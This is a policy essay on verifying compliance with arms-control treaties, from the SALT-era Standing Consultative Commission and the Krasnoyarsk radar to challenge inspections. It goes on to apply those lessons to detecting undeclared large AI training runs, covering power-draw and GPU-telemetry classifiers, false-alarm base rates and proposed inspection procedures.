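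Governments have good reasons to keep evidence secret. Publishing it may expose a source or show a violator what to hide, and SIPRI adds that uncertainty about the inspector's abilities helps deter cheating. But secrecy makes an accusation less persuasive. Suppose an ally thinks a violation is 10% likely, and believes that Washington would make an accusation 60% of the time if there were a violation and 20% of the time if there were not. An accusation alone should raise the ally's estimate only to 25%. If the ally then finds independent evidence that is ten times as probable under a violation as under compliance, its estimate should rise to 77%.

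No other government or intelligence service had confirmed the charge against China by 17 February 2026, according to a Polish analysis, PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026). Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, proposed technical talks with China and Russia on voluntary measures to detect very small tests, according to the association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). Such talks could produce evidence that governments can share, and the United States would not have to reveal how it reached its own conclusion.

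## Confidential consultation from the Standing Consultative Commission onward

Many treaties provide a consultation forum, a standing body in which one party can ask another to explain something suspicious, usually in confidence. This gives a government that doubts another state's compliance an option besides staying silent or making a public accusation. Because a question is not an accusation, a state that has complied can answer without defending its reputation, and one that has violated the treaty can stop without admitting anything.

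The best-known forum is the Standing Consultative Commission, which the United States and the Soviet Union set up in December 1972. It served the two main SALT I agreements of that year. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited missile defences, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles.

### How the commission worked

The ABM Treaty required the commission to consider questions about compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous", so one government could raise something puzzling without accusing the other of breaking the treaty. The commission also worked out procedures for dismantling old launchers. It had no inspectors, and each side decided how much information to give.

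Robert Buchheim and his predecessor as American commissioner, Sidney Graybeal, described the Standing Consultative Commission's routine at a secret hearing, later published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). Each side sent a commissioner, a deputy, an executive secretary and as many advisers as it wanted. The two delegations met in Geneva at least twice a year, and either side could call an extra session. The commission's regulations allowed it to publish its proceedings only if both commissioners agreed. Graybeal told the senators that this rule bound the commission but gave neither commissioner a veto over what his government chose to publish.

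Before the United States raised a question in Geneva, a working group from several agencies reviewed the intelligence and the president decided whether to proceed, according to a Pentagon paper attached to Connor's *SALT Compliance* (1976), a White House memorandum. This process stopped at least one false alarm. In October and November 1975, an American early-warning satellite detected several unexplained events in the Soviet Union, and officials feared that lasers were interfering with it. By January, analysts had concluded that the events were large fires from broken gas pipelines. The United States never raised the matter in the commission, although the press had reported the suspicion.

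### Doubts settled in the 1970s

In 1973 the United States noticed new silos of an unfamiliar design at Soviet missile bases. If they were for missiles, they violated the freeze on launchers. President Nixon raised the matter with Leonid Brezhnev that June, and the Soviet Union answered that the silos were launch-control centres. American officials could not confirm this at first. In early 1975 they took the question to the commission, worried that the Soviet Union might later convert as many as 150 such silos to hold missiles. Further intelligence supported the Soviet answer, and the United States closed the matter in early 1977. The false alarm ended without a formal accusation or any change by the Soviet Union.

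A second doubt concerned the radar of the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile. The ABM Treaty forbade testing air-defence equipment "in an ABM mode", which meant roughly against long-range missiles. In 1973 and 1974 the United States picked up signals like the SA-5 radar's during Soviet missile tests, and in February 1975 it asked for an explanation. The Soviet Union replied that it had not tested any air-defence radar in this way, and that the treaty allowed it to use such radars as test-range instruments. By then the signals had stopped, and the United States closed the matter in April. The two governments later agreed on a statement defining "testing in ABM mode", according to Podvig's *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000).

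From 1973, American crews working on Minuteman missile silos covered them with shelters of about 2,700 square feet, several times larger than earlier shelters. The Soviet Union complained that the shelters hid the silos from its satellites. The United States replied that they only kept out the weather, but in 1977 it cut their size by almost half. The Soviet Union was still not satisfied, and in May 1979 the United States stopped using them.

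The Pentagon paper treated the end of the SA-5 signals as a sign that the Soviet Union had at least been circumventing the treaty. But the United States gave up its shelters while insisting that they had always been legal. A state may stop a legal activity because defending it isn't worth the trouble, so stopping is weak evidence of a violation. If governments treated stopping as a confession, states would have a reason to continue disputed activities.

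The commission also dealt with one breach. By early 1976 the Soviet Union had to dismantle 51 old launchers to make room for new ones on submarines, but it did not finish dismantling 41 of them on time. It admitted this before the United States could ask, promised to finish by 1 June, and agreed not to begin sea trials of any more such submarines until then. The State Department later reported that the Soviet Union had kept both promises, although the columnist Jack Anderson, citing American intelligence, wrote that the work took until October. Graybeal called this the only clear Soviet violation he knew of, and said he did not believe the Soviet Union had ever had more working launchers than it was allowed.

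Some doubts were hard to raise because asking about them would reveal secrets. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began to encrypt telemetry, the data that missiles transmit during test flights. The SALT II treaty of 1979, which the United States never ratified, allowed encryption unless it "impedes verification". SIPRI's *Technology and politics* blames this poorly defined condition for one of the most serious compliance disputes of the 1980s. Graybeal had defended the vague wording because a precise list would have told the Soviet Union which signals the United States needed. His concern was reasonable, but the wording also left the commission without an agreed standard for settling the dispute.

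### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In July 1983 American intelligence discovered a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, probably a year or more after work had begun. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country and facing outward, because an inland radar could also help guide a nationwide missile defence. This one was more than 700 km from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory, according to *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018).

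According to The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, the American commissioner, General Richard Ellis, told his Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, that the radar violated the treaty. The Soviet Union replied that the radar was for tracking spacecraft, which the treaty permitted. As Koch and colleagues note, even critics of the Reagan administration's compliance policy found this unconvincing, because the radar's design and location did not suit spacecraft tracking. In January 1984 the administration included the radar in its first public compliance report. The CIA concluded in 1986 that the radar's main task was to detect and track missiles, and that it closed the last gap in the Soviet early-warning network. An early-warning radar was less alarming than a nationwide defence, but the treaty still forbade one at that site.

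For years, Moscow tried to settle the dispute without admitting a violation. In 1985 it offered to stop work on the radar if the United States gave up its new radars in Greenland and Britain, and in 1987 it let American congressmen visit the site and then paused construction. During a review of the treaty in Geneva in August 1988, a Soviet negotiator informally suggested that the two countries run the radar together to track objects in deep space. He added that a faction in the Kremlin strongly opposed destroying it, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*.

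The United States insisted on demolition, and the review broke up. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*, Washington said it might declare a "material breach", which would have given it legal grounds to abandon the treaty. The Soviet Union then handed the site to its Academy of Sciences. An ambassador quoted in the newspaper's *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* said the dispute had become a matter of "face".

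In September 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions. A month later he told the Soviet parliament that building it had been "an open violation" of the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*.

### Two verdicts on the commission

Critics thought that the commission buried violations. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's Defense Secretary, called it "an Orwellian memory-hole". Dewey complained in 1987 that the United States had raised Soviet violations there "with minimal results", and that the commission's records were closed to Congress. The complaint about Congress does not fit the 1970s, when, according to Buchheim, the government gave six congressional committees summaries of the compliance discussions.

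The commission's defenders blamed political leaders. Everard argues in *Arms Control Discourse* that the Reagan administration played down the commission's role from 1981 to 1985, and that public charges of cheating made it harder to hold useful talks there. Before Reagan took office, the Senate Intelligence Committee had concluded from the SALT I record that the commission was "a valuable forum for resolving compliance issues."

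The Krasnoyarsk case does not fully support either side. The United States used the commission, and the U.S. government (1988) said it had pressed its case there and through other channels for more than five years. But it went public within about six months of finding the radar, which left little time for a quiet settlement. More time might not have helped, because giving up the Krasnoyarsk radar meant tearing down an enormous, expensive building in full view of American satellites, whereas the Soviet Union could switch off an SA-5 radar in a day. The commission could clear up misunderstandings and end activities that a state did not much value, but it could not make a state give up something it badly wanted. Koch and colleagues credit American persistence for the outcome, but concede that the Soviet Union might have resisted longer if Gorbachev had not come to power.

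### The successors

The commission lasted until the ABM Treaty ended in 2002. Later treaties had their own forums: the Special Verification Commission for the INF Treaty, the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission for START, and the Bilateral Consultative Commission for New START. All three allowed on-site inspections, so their commissions also had to settle practical details. New START's negotiators even agreed that inspectors could bring "two rolls of adhesive tape", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*.

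These forums did not always settle larger disputes. In 2016 the United States took its charge about the 9M729 missile to the INF commission, which had not met for 13 years and did not resolve the matter. Russia complained for years in New START's commission that it could not confirm the United States had made certain submarine launch tubes and bombers unable to carry nuclear weapons.

New START's commission stopped working before the treaty expired. PBS's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits* reports that inspections ended in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The commission last met in October 2021. It was due to meet in Cairo in November 2022, but Russia called off the session shortly before it began. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023.

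New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no talks on a successor under way, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026). In September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said such talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). The two governments can still question each other through diplomats, but they have no regular meeting of specialists and no agreed limits to ask about.

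### Cuba's crop pest and Ukraine's laboratories

Under the biological weapons treaty, any party can ask for a formal meeting of all the parties to discuss a doubt. Cuba was the first to do so, in 1997. In October 1996, the crew of a Cuban airliner had seen an American crop-spraying plane release a mist over the province of Matanzas. That December, Cuba found *Thrips palmi* there, an insect that damages potatoes and other crops. When Cuba asked for an explanation, the United States replied that the pilot had released smoke so that the airliner could see him. Cuba did not accept this and requested a meeting, which took place in Geneva in August 1997.

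A dozen governments later sent written comments, and most saw no link between the flight and the insect. The chairman, British diplomat Ian Soutar, reported in December that the parties could not reach a definite conclusion because the subject was complex and too much time had passed.

The charge was probably mistaken. The insect had been spreading through the Caribbean since the 1980s and had already reached Cuba's neighbours, so it was likely to arrive whether or not anyone released it. Cuba acted as though its suspicion was sincere, since it asked Washington first and named a date, a place and an aircraft that others could check. But it had accused the United States of spreading diseases several times before, so it may also have welcomed the publicity.

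Russia requested the second such meeting in 2022. That March, soon after invading Ukraine, it had publicly accused the United States of supporting biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. The United Nations' disarmament chief told the Security Council that the UN knew of no such programme. For years, the United States had openly funded improvements to safety and disease monitoring at the laboratories. Russia cited the dangerous microbes kept there as evidence. Public health laboratories keep such microbes whether or not a country has a weapons programme, so the likelihood ratio of this evidence is close to 1.

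Russia asked for formal consultations only in June, three months after making the charge. When the parties met in August and September, the United States and Ukraine answered its questions, including one about an American patent for a drone that could release mosquitoes. The meeting ended without agreement. Russia then asked the Security Council to set up an investigation. Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

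Nobody can prove what Russian leaders believed, but a government that makes an accusation before asking questions probably cares more about the effect of the charge than about the answers. O'Neill's rule for accusations assumes that a government loses something by accusing a state that has complied. If the government gains instead, for instance by justifying a war, the rule's cut-off falls to zero or below and the government will accuse however weak the evidence is. The treaty does little to discourage this, because a consultative meeting cannot reject a charge unless everyone, including the accuser, agrees.

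### The inspection nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a much stronger tool. Any party can request a "challenge inspection" of any place in another party's territory, and the suspected state may not refuse it. The treaty's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its 41 members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The test ban treaty, by contrast, requires a majority to approve each inspection. Yet no government has requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997.

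One reason is that inspectors may find nothing, as happened with the Yinhe. The suspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country and can then keep them out of the site for up to 108 hours, which gives it about five days to clean up. It is also allowed to cover equipment that it says is unrelated to the treaty. Suppose a government is 70% sure of a violation, and inspectors would find proof of a real one half the time. They would find proof in only 35% of cases. In the other 65%, the accuser would look mistaken, even though the probability of a violation would still be 54%.

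A request may also expose intelligence sources, since the accuser has to name the place and explain its concern. If the Council decides that a government has abused its right to make requests, it can consider making that government pay part of the cost. The suspected state may retaliate with a request of its own.

Governments have preferred milder steps. In October 2021, 45 of them used the treaty's clarification procedure to question Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia had ten days to reply and responded within two with questions for Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. The OPCW sent fact-finding missions to Syria instead of a challenge inspection.

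The right to demand an inspection may still deter some violations, because no state can be sure it will never face one. But after nearly three decades without a request, a first request would look like a grave accusation, which makes governments even less willing to make one.

### What secrecy buys and what it costs

A government that makes accusations for public effect gains little from a confidential forum, because it has no audience there. Confidentiality also protects a compliant state from public suspicion and lets a state change its conduct without embarrassment. Buchheim thought privacy had made the exchanges in the Standing Consultative Commission "rather candid and direct".

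Outsiders, however, cannot tell whether the two sides have settled a problem or hidden it. In late 1974, American newspapers reported supposed Soviet violations, and the Soviet Union complained that the stories broke the rule on privacy. The Pentagon paper of 1976 admitted that sharing the facts with so few people may have encouraged rumours and false allegations, and had perhaps been "somewhat self-defeating". Melvin Laird, a former Defense Secretary, later published an article titled "Arms Control: The Russians Are Cheating!"

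In February 1978 Secretary of State Cyrus Vance gave the Senate a report on the doubts that the commission had discussed. According to *Trying to Soothe SALT's Critics*, the report said that the Soviet Union had exploited loopholes but had not committed any clear-cut violations. The Soviet Union objected to the report's publication that March. By July 1979 it had not formally raised the matter again, and it had brought new questions to the commission in the meantime.

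Graybeal recommended keeping discussions private while they were under way and then considering whether to publish the results. The Soviet reaction to Vance's report suggests that a forum can survive publication. Publication would still not satisfy every critic, because the public would have to trust a government's account of its own secret talks.

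## Power draw and other outside signs of undeclared AI training

Under an agreement on AI, a consultation forum might take up a doubt because somebody noticed an odd power reading, satellite image or order for chips. No such agreement is in force, so nobody knows from experience how often these signs would cast suspicion on a state that had complied. The error rates that several researchers published in 2026 all come from laboratories or simulations.

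Suppose that states ban undeclared training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. Training builds an AI model by running data through it and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, usually on thousands of specialized chips called GPUs. The same kind of chip can then run the finished model to answer users' questions, which engineers call inference. The agreement would not restrict inference. An American executive order of October 2023 used the same limit, requiring developers to report training runs above it until the government rescinded the order in January 2025 (Rahman and Tajdari 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*).

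### Five signs and what can imitate them

| Sign | What it can show | Innocent causes |
|---|---|---|
| Grid demand | A site uses a lot of electricity, day and night | Serving users, scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, cooling in hot weather |
| Heat seen from space | A building gives off a lot of heat | The same, plus other industry and sunshine on the roof |
| Power fluctuations | Many chips are working in step | Processing in large batches, scientific simulations, hardware tests, the chips' own power controllers |
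| Chip purchases | Somebody could train a large model | Cloud services, research, replacement of old chips |
| Network traffic | Chips or sites are exchanging a lot of data | Scientific simulations, backups, serving large models |

None of these signs has a false alarm rate measured in the field.

Inspectors can use grid demand to distinguish a large computing site from an office block, but they can learn little from it about what the computers are doing. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the strain that AI puts on power systems, describes training and inference as needing comparable amounts of power. Training keeps thousands of chips near full power for days or months, so in hourly readings it resembles a large, steady industrial load. A cryptocurrency mine can look much the same. Cooling systems also work harder on hot days, so if the alarm threshold were a fixed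 level of consumption, a heatwave could push many sites over it at once.

Heat measured from space is mostly a rougher indicator of power draw, since nearly all the electricity a computer uses ends up as heat. Wind, cloud and the type of cooling system also affect what a satellite records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) classes satellite images among the "less robust" supplements to other methods, such as sensors inside data centres and interviews with staff.

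Chip purchases are a more promising sign. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect tracking chips to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres, partly because the supply chain is narrow. But a purchase shows only what the buyer could do with the chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI developers together probably hold less than half of the world's AI computing power, so a large order from another buyer is quite normal.

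Network traffic can help reveal training because chips that train a model together have to exchange large updates, while a model answering questions in text sends out very little data. This difference could help inspectors a great deal inside a data centre, but it is less useful from outside because much of the traffic between chips never leaves the building. Heavy traffic on the site's external cables may just be a backup.

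### Recognizing training by its power

Fast changes in power contain more information than hourly totals. The chips in a large training run calculate together at high power, then exchange results at lower power, typically repeating this cycle about once a second. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres in which these simultaneous peaks left only about 3% of the power supply unused during training, compared with about 21% during inference, when the chips peak at different times.

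Rahman and Tajdari tested whether a program could recognize training from nine readings that GPUs report, including power, temperature and memory use. They collected 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, and the program classified 98.2% of cases correctly. Its false positive rate was 3.06% on 30-second windows. At that rate, a chip that never trained anything would produce about 88 false positives a day, although they would probably come in clusters.

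The program worked well on unfamiliar hardware if it was trained on a wide enough range of chips. The researchers left each of nine GPU types out of training in turn, then tested the program on ordinary workloads from the omitted type. Accuracy was 100% for eight types and above 99% for the ninth. Programs trained on a single type of consumer card did much worse, often with accuracy below 50% on data-centre chips. The readings come from inside the chip, so an inspector would need the operator's cooperation and a way to trust the readings.

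In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor that an inspector could own around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 GPU. They recorded 930 five-second traces covering 17 AI models and 25 other workloads. Their program separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training was a drop in power at the end of each step, when the chip updates the model. They did not test other hardware.

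Such results may not hold on new recordings, even from the same type of GPU. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on such recordings. In the windows recorded while a model was reading users' prompts, a routine part of inference, one classifier mistook 2.4% for training and the other mistook all of them.

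Kimpson's own method learns what the declared work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else, rather than trying to recognize training. In 8.8 hours of declared work on one H200, it raised one false alarm, but the chip was idle for almost all of that time. No alarm occurred in the less than half an hour the chip spent answering users, though the true false alarm rate during such work could still be as high as six an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 27,000 a day at a site with 10,000 chips, if inspectors monitored each chip separately.

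The method also depends on a complete and recent record of the declared work. When Kimpson left prompt-reading out of the record, the monitor flagged all prompt-reading. With a short record made on a single day, it flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. The monitor was also in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI computing. Kimpson counts this as correct, because an alarm here means only "undeclared". But under an agreement that bans undeclared training, a laboratory that forgot to declare a weather simulation would have committed no violation, so the alarm would be false.

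The evidence for a whole data centre comes from simulation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the once-a-second rhythm in simulated readings from a single meter. Their method detected at least 96% of ordinary training runs, with a 1% probability of a false alarm in each five-minute window. The meter had to take at least two readings a second, so the method would not work with hourly electricity data.

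A day contains 288 such windows, so a compliant site would still produce about three false alarms a day. To judge the day as a whole, Kimpson and colleagues compare each window with 5,000 simulated ones in which inference takes the place of the large training run. They find the share, p, that look at least as much like training, and convert it into a score:

e = 1 / (2√p)

They multiply the scores as the day goes on and raise an alarm if the product passes 1,000. A window in the top 1% scores 5, while a typical one scores about 0.7, so the product at a compliant site tends to shrink. If p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the average score is 1. If the windows are also independent, the chance that the product ever passes 1,000 is at most 0.1%, however long the inspector watches. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the test raised three false alarms, or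 0.15%.

That figure may not hold at a real site. The paper had to use its own model of how power varies during inference, and does not check it against measurements. It also lists harmless activities that could produce a similar rhythm, such as servers that only read prompts, or overnight processing in large batches. Tests on a real GPU showed a rhythm that came from the chip's own power controller. According to the paper, this should matter less at a large site, because the controllers of 10,000 chips would not keep in step. Their combined signal would be only about 100 times as strong as one chip's, while a synchronized training signal would be 10,000 times as strong.

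| Test | Data | Main result | Errors on innocent work | Unfamiliar hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs, nine GPU types | 98.2% accuracy | 3.06% of cases | Above 99% accuracy on ordinary work |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 traces, one GPU | 97% accuracy | Included in the 3% of wrong labels | Not tested |
| Kimpson | 23.4 hours, one GPU | Flagged all windows of openly run training in development data | One alarm in 8.8 hours, mostly idle | Not tested |
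| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data centre | Found at least 96% of ordinary runs | 1% per five minutes; 0.15% per day with the combined test | Not tested |

### Ten thousand sites and one violation

When Rahman and Tajdari's program reported training, it was right 97% of the time, but 62% of the runs it was tested on were training runs. If only one chip in 10,000 were training a model and the error rates stayed the same, about one report in 300 would be correct, by Bayes' rule.

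An international inspectorate would need a much better test. Suppose it checks 10,000 sites every day with a false alarm probability of 0.1%. If every site complies, it will have ten false alarms a day. Now suppose that one site is violating the agreement and that the test catches it 95% of the time. The share of alarms that are real is

0.95 / (0.95 + 9,999 × 0.001) = 8.7%

or about one in twelve. Over a year the inspectorate would have some 3,650 false alarms, and each compliant site would have a 31% chance of at least one. The calculation also takes for granted that somebody is cheating. If there is only a 10% chance that even one site is in violation, about one alarm in a hundred is real.

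| False alarm probability per site per day | False alarms a day, 10,000 sites | Share of alarms that are real, 10,000 sites | Share of alarms that are real, 1,000 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.9% | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8.7% | 49% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 49% | 90% |

Watching fewer sites helps as much as improving the test. There are between a few hundred and about 1,300 data centres above 10 megawatts, so an agreement limited to them would have results close to those in the right-hand column.

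Repeated tests may also help, depending on what causes the false alarms. Suppose the cause is random noise, so that each day's result at a compliant site is independent of the last. If the inspectorate acts only when a site triggers the alarm on two days running, it will get a false pair of alarms about once every 100 days. It will still catch the violator on 90% of pairs of days, and 99% of the repeated alarms will be real.

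Suppose instead that ten of the 10,000 sites run some harmless workload with a steady one-second rhythm and trigger the alarm every day. On the first day the inspectorate gets ten false alarms, as before. On the second day it gets all ten again, so still only about one repeated alarm in twelve is real. This is bias, so somebody has to find out what each of the ten sites is doing. Kimpson and colleagues suggest keeping a list of harmless rhythms for each site, much as physicists searching for gravitational waves keep lists of signals that come from their own instruments. Making such a list requires access to the site's hardware.

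Field trials could show which kind of error dominates, but they would have to be long. To be 95% confident that the false alarm probability is no higher than 0.1% a day, inspectors would need about 3,000 days of monitoring at compliant sites without a false alarm, for example 300 days at each of ten sites. Even a trial of that length would not show how the test performs at sites unlike those ten.

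### Estimates that run too high

The agreement bans only undeclared runs above the limit, so inspectors who recognize training must still estimate its size. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) point out in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that a power reading alone gives only a rough estimate of the amount of computation, because meter noise averages out over time but the energy needed for each operation varies.

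An outside analyst would probably start from the number of chips:

operations = chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

Take 25,000 chips with a peak rate of 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100, running for 100 days.

| What the analyst assumes | Estimated operations |
|---|---|
| 40% of peak, 16-bit numbers | 8.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 50% of peak, 16-bit numbers | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
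| 40% of peak, 8-bit numbers, at twice the peak rate | 1.7 × 10²⁶ |
| As in the first row, but serving users half of the time | 4.3 × 10²⁵ |

The chips and dates are the same in every row, yet the estimates differ by a factor of four and fall on both sides of the limit. Estimating the number of chips from power data would add another error. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* cites servers that peaked at 8.4 kilowatts although their manufacturer rated them at 10.2. An analyst who divided a site's power by that rating would count 18% too few servers.

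Public estimates of the size of Anthropic's training runs have typically been too high, according to the company's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the models it released that year, including some of the most advanced available, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

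One such estimate came from Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI computing on the web forum LessWrong. In a discussion there, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Nesov recalled guessing 3 × 10²⁶ operations for the Opus 4 family of Claude models. After the disclosure, he thought Anthropic had probably used half as many chips as he had assumed and a slower, 16-bit number format, which together would cut his estimate to about a quarter. This is still a guess because Anthropic did not give a figure for each model.

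Errors this large would make it very unfair to judge compliance with a limit from outside. The next table uses the same kind of bell curve as the seismic example, with estimates that scatter by a factor of 2 and an alarm threshold at the legal limit of 10²⁶.

| True size of the run | Chance of a false alarm without bias | Chance of a false alarm if estimates are three times too high |
|---|---|---|
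| 2 × 10²⁵ | Almost none | 7% |
| 5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5% | 87% |
| 8 × 10²⁵ | 26% | 99% |

A developer that used half of what the agreement allows would almost certainly come under suspicion, as the Soviet Union did when American analysts misjudged the rock under its test site.

Inspectors could respond by raising the alarm threshold to 3 × 10²⁶, but the bias may differ for other developers. If estimates for one of them are accurate on average, the higher threshold would reduce the chance of catching a run of 2 × 10²⁶ from 97.5% to 13%. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish believes the company trains its models more efficiently than its competitors. If so, a correction based on Anthropic would be too large for the others.

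The equivalent of the seismologists' calibration explosions would be a set of training runs, from several developers and on several types of chip, whose size inspectors had confirmed on site. The big AI laboratories normally keep such figures secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing Anthropic's had a downside.

### When the same capability needs less computation

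A limit on operations is useful only if it roughly tracks what a model can do. McCandlish says that many recent gains came from better algorithms as well as more computation, and that a limit of 10²⁶ operations by itself could miss some capable models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which placed many tests of AI models on a single scale, estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ a year later. The limit could then allow a run that produces a dangerous model and prohibit a harmless one.

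Lowering the limit in an international agreement would make the inspectors' work harder, though it is the obvious remedy. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ operations as the threshold for regulating models from large developers. On the assumptions in the first row of the chip table, a run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days takes about 29,000 chips, whose servers would draw around 30 megawatts before cooling. A run of 10²⁵ in the same time takes about 2,900 chips and 3 megawatts. Many more buildings use 3 megawatts than 30, so inspectors would have to watch more sites for a weaker signal, and a smaller share of alarms would be real.

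The definition of a training run is becoming less clear as well. Epoch AI notes that when the European Union drafted its AI Act, the initial stage of training accounted for 90% to 99% of the computation used to develop a model. Developers now also use large amounts of computation to generate artificial training data and to improve a model's reasoning after that stage, and current rules often don't count this. Generating training data is inference, so a power sensor that classified it correctly would not count it as training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation.

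Computation still matters. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and Anthropic's statement covered most but not all of its models. Nesov argues that the company's most capable models may have used more than 10²⁶ operations, and that matching them might still take about that many even with the latest algorithms. A limit on computation could therefore still cover the largest projects for a time, if governments revised it often. McCandlish wants rules to consider what a model can do as well as the size of its training run. Inspectors would have to test the model itself to learn what it can do, because they could not find this out from a power meter or a satellite.

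## Alarm procedures proposed for an AI agreement

Even with a good test, an inspectorate that watched 10,000 data centres could face about ten false alarms a day. Researchers have proposed several procedures to follow between such an alarm and an accusation. The proposals differ mainly on who should start an inquiry and how much it should reveal.

### Automatic triggers or a vote

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a June 2026 paper by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, proposes that some anomalies in computing should trigger an inspection automatically, because governments tend not to demand one when the suspected state has a powerful ally. Inspectors would also visit sites after other anomalies, at a state's request or on a routine schedule. The proposed AI inspectorate would rely mainly on a permanent network that collects power-grid data, chip export records and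 patterns in the use of cloud services. The paper bases this design on a database at Uppsala University of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties, which shows that international inspectorates use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other.

With an automatic trigger, no government has to risk making the first accusation. The trigger also commits the inspectorate to following up alarms, as an announced threshold does in the inspection games. But Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave open how to calibrate it. If every false alarm led to a visit, inspectors would make about 3,650 needless visits a year. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities of all kinds a year, by the same authors' count. Inspectors would also be hard to recruit, because the IAEA and the OPCW pay theirs $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior AI engineers may earn $500,000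 to $3 million.

In September the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), the Uppsala institute behind the database, described an online tool that scores treaties on six features. One is whether inspections start automatically or a state can delay or reject them. Users set each feature's weight, so the scores do not show which treaties worked best.

The most detailed alternative is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) meant to halt work on AI much smarter than people. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. A government with doubts about another state's compliance would notify that state and the treaty's Executive Council. The suspected state would have to acknowledge the question within 36 hours and answer it within five days,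 half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If doubts remained, the council could arrange closed technical sessions or order a challenge inspection. The state would then have 24 hours to open the site, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving it in the meantime.

However, the council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. On an ordinary reading of "consensus", either country could block an inspection of its own territory, which is a worse obstacle than the one the Uppsala researchers wanted to remove. Scher and colleagues partly compensate by giving both countries all the monitoring data and the right to make their own assessments. If one country blocked an inspection, the other would still have evidence from monitoring but no access to the site.

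### What more monitoring gives away

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that more data can also make an agreement harder to reach. Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China must declare large training runs in advance. A joint secretariat would check compliance by comparing records of chip use with chip inventories, and would ask for access when something looked wrong. The same records could show how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power and which sites do military work. Even a series of harmless-looking totals might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if a rival stored the data and analysed them years later with better AI.

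States would therefore restrict what they share, and inspectors would have more doubt. Opponents of the agreement could use that doubt to demand stronger proof, which would require still more access. Daley concludes that technology cannot settle how much doubt is acceptable. In the test-ban talks of the early 1960s, the rival figures of seven and three inspections a year were both political judgements.

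This is an argument by analogy, but it has historical support. Coe and Vaynman describe how Britain resisted arms inspections between the world wars because it feared revealing its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them. The most successful agreement of the period limited only large warships, which each side could count through espionage.

Daley proposes that the inspected state be able to check what the secretariat collected, kept and passed on. Daley also proposes a panel, trusted by both sides, that would test how well the monitoring works against agreed methods of evasion and publish its conclusions with uncertainty ranges, while keeping the methods secret. Published ranges would have exposed the safety margin hidden in the American estimates of Soviet test yields. A government would still have to decide what risk to accept, and Daley concedes that the panel would be useless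 if the two sides did not trust it.

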